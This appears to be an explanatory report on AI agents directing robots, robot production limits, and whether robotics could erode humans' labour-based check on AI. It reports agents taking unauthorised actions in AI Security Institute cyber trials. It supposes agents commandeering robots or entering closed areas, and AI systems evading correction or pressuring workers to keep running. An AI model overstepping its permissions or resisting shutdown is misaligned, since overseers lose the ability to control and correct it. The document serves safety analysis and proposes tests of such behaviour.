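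UA.News reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised real-world actions in cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, in 10 of 122 runs overall. The institute found that some of the tasks were very hard or impossible as set, and that some agents went outside the intended boundaries when they met an obstacle.

### Whether fleet agents would do the same

None of these incidents involved a robot, so applying them to fleets is an inference. It is worth taking seriously, partly because the same models now direct robots and partly because impossible tasks are common in physical work, where a box may be missing or a door locked. An agent given such a task could send a robot through a closed area or take one from another team. Some agents that work with robots, such as ENPIRE's, already have very broad access.

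There are also reasons to expect fewer problems with robots. A cybersecurity test asks the model to find ways past barriers, so a model doing the task well can easily go too far, whereas a delivery order does not ask for this. Robots also move slowly and in plain sight, and current models control them poorly enough that many attempts to overstep would fail. This last reason will weaken as models improve.

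The inference is probably strongest for agents that can write and run their own code, and weakest for those that can only request deliveries from a fleet manager. Researchers could check this in a simulated warehouse by asking an agent for a box that no robot can reach without entering a closed aisle, then counting how often the agent reports that the job is impossible and how often it tries to send a robot in anyway. Running the test with both kinds of access would show how much it helps to limit an agent to delivery requests.

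## What robots could add to the power of more capable AI

When a warehouse agent sends a robot into a closed aisle, staff can stop the robot and clear up afterwards. A more serious concern is about future AI systems that people might be unable to correct or switch off by ordinary means. Robots matter here because people currently do the physical work that keeps AI running. The argument has three steps:

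1. AI systems depend on people to supply power, make chips, repair equipment and carry out experiments.
2. Robots directed by AI could take over enough of this work to reduce that dependence.
3. People would then lose a practical check on a system that they couldn't otherwise correct, because refusing to do the work would no longer stop it.

Someone can accept that AI depends on people and still doubt that robots will change this soon, or that people refusing to work would ever be much of a check on AI. The argument concerns what could happen if an AI system acted against people, and doesn't establish that any would.

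### The physical work behind an AI system

According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, robots would have to mine and transport raw materials, build chip factories and run them before AI could expand its own supply of chips without people. Today, people maintain power stations and replace failed parts in data centres. If a model proposes a new battery material, somebody has to mix it and measure how it performs. Even ENPIRE's coding agents, which ran robot experiments overnight, relied on people to build the stations and keep the fleet working.

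A data centre might fail within days or weeks without repairs to its power supply and cooling, but its existing chips could keep working for years without new ones. An AI system would therefore need far less robot labour to keep running for a while than to grow. But running even one data centre involves many different jobs, and today's robots can do few of them without help.

### Spreading skill through software

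AI can gain more physical labour by making better use of existing robots or by building new ones. Isola's argument about cloud agents concerns existing robots. Isola adds that these robots may need no new sensors, motors or onboard processors, and that the same could apply to any internet-connected device.

Mainly, robots could gain new abilities faster. An improvement to one cloud agent could reach many types of robot at once, so people would have less time to notice what a robot can do and decide where to use it.

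Isola's caveats about delay and reliability apply here too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, though he suspects both problems can be solved. He expects owners to control access through permissions, but warns that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers.

Delay matters less for robots that can hold still. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm, for example in laboratories and light manufacturing. But a software update can't change a robot's body, so a welding arm bolted to a factory floor can't replace a pump in a power station, however capable the model that directs it.

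### Why robot counts overstate general-purpose labour

The world had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The standard definition, quoted in the federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), covers any reprogrammable "multipurpose manipulator" that moves along at least three axes. An arm counts as multipurpose if an engineer can program it for another job, even if it can't do everything a person could do in its place, so these robots are not equivalent to 5 million workers. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots went into handling goods and tending machines, and 16% into welding and soldering.

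Larger totals are even less useful as a measure of labour because they include machines such as robot vacuum cleaners, which can't help an AI system repair a power line. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mainly for household jobs.

Humanoids come closer to general-purpose workers, but there are very few of them. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 were produced. The federation's count includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out research and entertainment, which probably explains much of the gap. Even so, Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000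 sales worldwide* reports that many of the humanoids it did count went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. Carmakers were testing a few dozen at most in their plants.

A robot count can also understate how much labour robots supply, because a robot that works around the clock covers three eight-hour shifts. But a robot that tends one machine all night can't do the other jobs in the factory.

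### How long it takes to multiply the stock

If the number of robots doubles every $T$ years, a stock of $N_0$ grows after $t$ years to

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

At 9% a year, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / \ln 1.09$, or about 8 years. The stock has grown slightly faster, more than doubling in seven years. The federation forecasts steady growth in annual installations, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

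Some researchers think that AI could make growth much faster by directing robots to build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. It calculates how quickly such an economy could reproduce its own machinery, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

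Those estimates are for physical output, but applying the same rates to robots shows how much the doubling time matters:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | From 5 million to 50 million | From 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Growth of the robot stock in 2025 | 27 years | 61 years |
| 1 year | AI Frontiers' estimate for a fully automated economy | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |
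| 1 week | The fast case that Forethought's researchers discuss | 3.3 weeks | 7.6 weeks |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast, because mines and power stations would have to grow just as fast. In Davidson and MacAskill's account, AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without human labour, and much later machines build things atom by atom. Weekly doubling would therefore not begin as soon as a capable agent appeared.

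### What limits production

Growth stays exponential only if every necessary input grows too. Humanoids need *reducers*, gear units that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid uses six, so even if humanoid makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots did all the assembly but people made the reducers, adding assembly robots wouldn't raise that limit.

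This limit is about 30 times current production, and the supply can expand. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need far less precise manufacturing than computer chips. Factories also take time to build, with 6 to 9 months being fast in China and two years or more typical in most Western countries. Agility Robotics' factory was making perhaps 150 to 500 humanoids a year against a target of 10,000.

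Past emergencies suggest how fast production can grow when demand is very strong. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by a factor of 2.8 a year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to become a major industry, even with massive government funding. Denain and Rivière imagine a comparable surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

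Their estimates assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and largely leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves. The estimates are therefore compatible with the faster forecasts, but they show that people would have to build much of the first generation. Factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

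Robots also wear out. Factories installed more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, but the total stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 must have dropped out of the count. Close to a third of the new robots only replaced old ones. A self-sustaining robot industry would have to build replacements and repair existing robots before it could grow.

### Touch and unplanned repairs

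In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robot hands are a more basic obstacle than production. He has long experience, as his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, but he also has a commercial interest in the question because he now works at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. He says that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already had good ways to record the signal and prepare it for a learning system. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch.

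People rely on touch to handle objects. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, fumbled with others and took four times as long. A video of the first attempt would record how her fingers moved but not what she felt, so Brooks thinks companies training humanoids on such videos are collecting the wrong data. He also argues that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

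Parts of this argument have good replies. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, so a robot with a poor sense of touch might manage many jobs slowly. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that software has often compensated for simple hardware. People can also redesign the work. Brooks himself describes how soft packaging and suction grippers developed together, which made parcels easier for robots to pick up. Engineers could similarly design data centres so that a simple gripper can slide parts out.

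But redesign works best when someone can predict the job. Repairs often involve a corroded bolt, a hidden leak or a cable in the wrong place, and equipment already in use was built for human hands. AI would most need robots for these jobs if people stopped helping, so Brooks's objection is stronger for repair work than for warehouse work. Later successes with general-purpose models haven't resolved it, since GPT-6 Astra could place a block in a bowl but usually failed to fit a puzzle piece.

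Brooks also doubts that robots will become cheap the way computers did, because a machine can't shrink if it still has to lift the same load. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that prices "might" fall fourfold. Prices for four-legged robots have already fallen further. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with basic models at about $1,600. But these small robots don't do the lifting a person does, so Brooks could still be right about robots that do.

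### General agents and specialised policies

Another objection is that specialised policies will stay ahead of general agents at physical work. Isola concedes that dedicated systems perform far better, and some agents made a good arm policy worse by supervising it.

An agent can benefit from a specialised policy without outperforming it, because it can call the policy as a tool or help to train a better one. Better policies would let the agent do more, even if it remained poor at moving a robot arm directly.

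The objection is stronger against the idea that robots could gain new abilities almost overnight. If each type of robot still needs its own data and training, new abilities will spread only as fast as that work gets done. AI could speed it up, but Luo and colleagues found no physical study that demonstrated the recursive self-improvement that some forecasts assume.

### How much of a check human labour provides

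Suppose robots learn to do 99 of the 100 jobs in a power station. The station still stops if nobody does the last one, so it could depend on people until automation is almost complete. But it would need far fewer people by then. An AI system, or whoever controls it, could pay, persuade or threaten a small maintenance crew much more easily than a whole industry.

Refusing to work is also a check only if people recognise the danger and act together. Most would probably keep working for ordinary wages, perhaps without knowing that an AI system had made the plans. Forethought's first phase, in which AI directs human workers, needs no robots. For some time, hiring people might therefore be easier for a capable system than replacing them.

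The check is still valuable because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works, and the model can't remove it by editing a file. People could also cut a data centre's power, no matter who normally maintains the building. To prevent that, an AI system would need guards or robots that could use force, not just robots that could do repairs.

Robots would probably remove the check gradually at first, as fewer people were needed, and then quickly once robots could do the last few jobs. The most dangerous arrangement would be one AI system directing the robots in power stations, chip factories and data centres. Separate systems, owners and stop controls would preserve much of the check even with extensive automation.

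### Accidents, misuse and AI acting against people

These three dangers require different things to go wrong. An accident can happen without hostile intent. Isola's kind of spread would make it more likely that many robots share the same mistakes, even if robots never built other robots.

To misuse robots, a person or government must control them. A hacker could do serious damage with one fleet. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour could ignore strikes and resignations. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a rapid industrial expansion. In these cases the AI may follow its instructions perfectly, so a model that obeys more reliably would make the problem worse.

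The third danger is that an AI system pursues a goal against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The loss of control would last only if the system avoided correction and secured enough human or robotic labour to keep running. Software agents exceeded their permitted tasks in 2026, but none of those incidents showed an agent trying to build an independent supply of power and chips. This danger therefore has the least direct evidence, though its consequences could be the hardest to reverse.

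### What people could gain

More capable robots could also do a lot of good. A robot that inspects a damaged chemical plant can spare a worker from entering it, and inspection is among the main uses of four-legged robots, of which producers made about 81,000 in 2025. SPINE-HT tested a similar use in a chemical-spill mission, though only in a safe office park.

In medicine, sales of surgical robots rose 57% to 8,400 in 2025. This is evidence of demand for precise surgical tools, not for robots that can care for someone alone. Helping a frail person out of bed requires a good sense of force and touch, so Brooks's objection applies there too. In science, an agent with a laboratory arm could run experiments overnight and use the results to choose the next one. Robotics researchers already do this with ENPIRE, and chemists or biologists could gain even more if their equipment were as easy to reset.

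A robot that could repair a valve in a flooded power station would spare a person from dangerous work, but it would also make AI slightly less dependent on people. Holding back all such robots would leave people doing that dangerous work. It makes more sense to keep control of the robots divided and to keep enough people trained to run essential services without them.

### Evidence that would change the picture

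| Question | Would strengthen the concern | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Does skill spread through software alone? | One agent works reliably on many unfamiliar robots soon after gaining access | Each type still needs months of its own data and training |
| Can robots handle unplanned repairs? | Robots keep a data centre running for months while people only watch | Unusual faults still need a person or a remote operator |
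| Can robots build robots? | Human hours per robot fall steeply across mining, parts, construction and assembly | Assembly becomes automatic, but parts and maintenance still depend on people |
| Is fine touch necessary? | Robots with simple hands learn varied manual jobs from little data | Progress stalls until better hands and touch sensors arrive |
| Would an agent resist correction? | In tests, agents hide actions or keep control of robots after an order to stop | Successive models stop when told to, even during long or impossible tasks |

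A months-long repair trial would be a good way to measure how much human work robots still need. Engineers could introduce faults that the robots had never practised repairing, let people step in only when necessary, and record the hours they worked. Sales figures alone would be much less informative, because companies could buy a million humanoids that still need remote operators.
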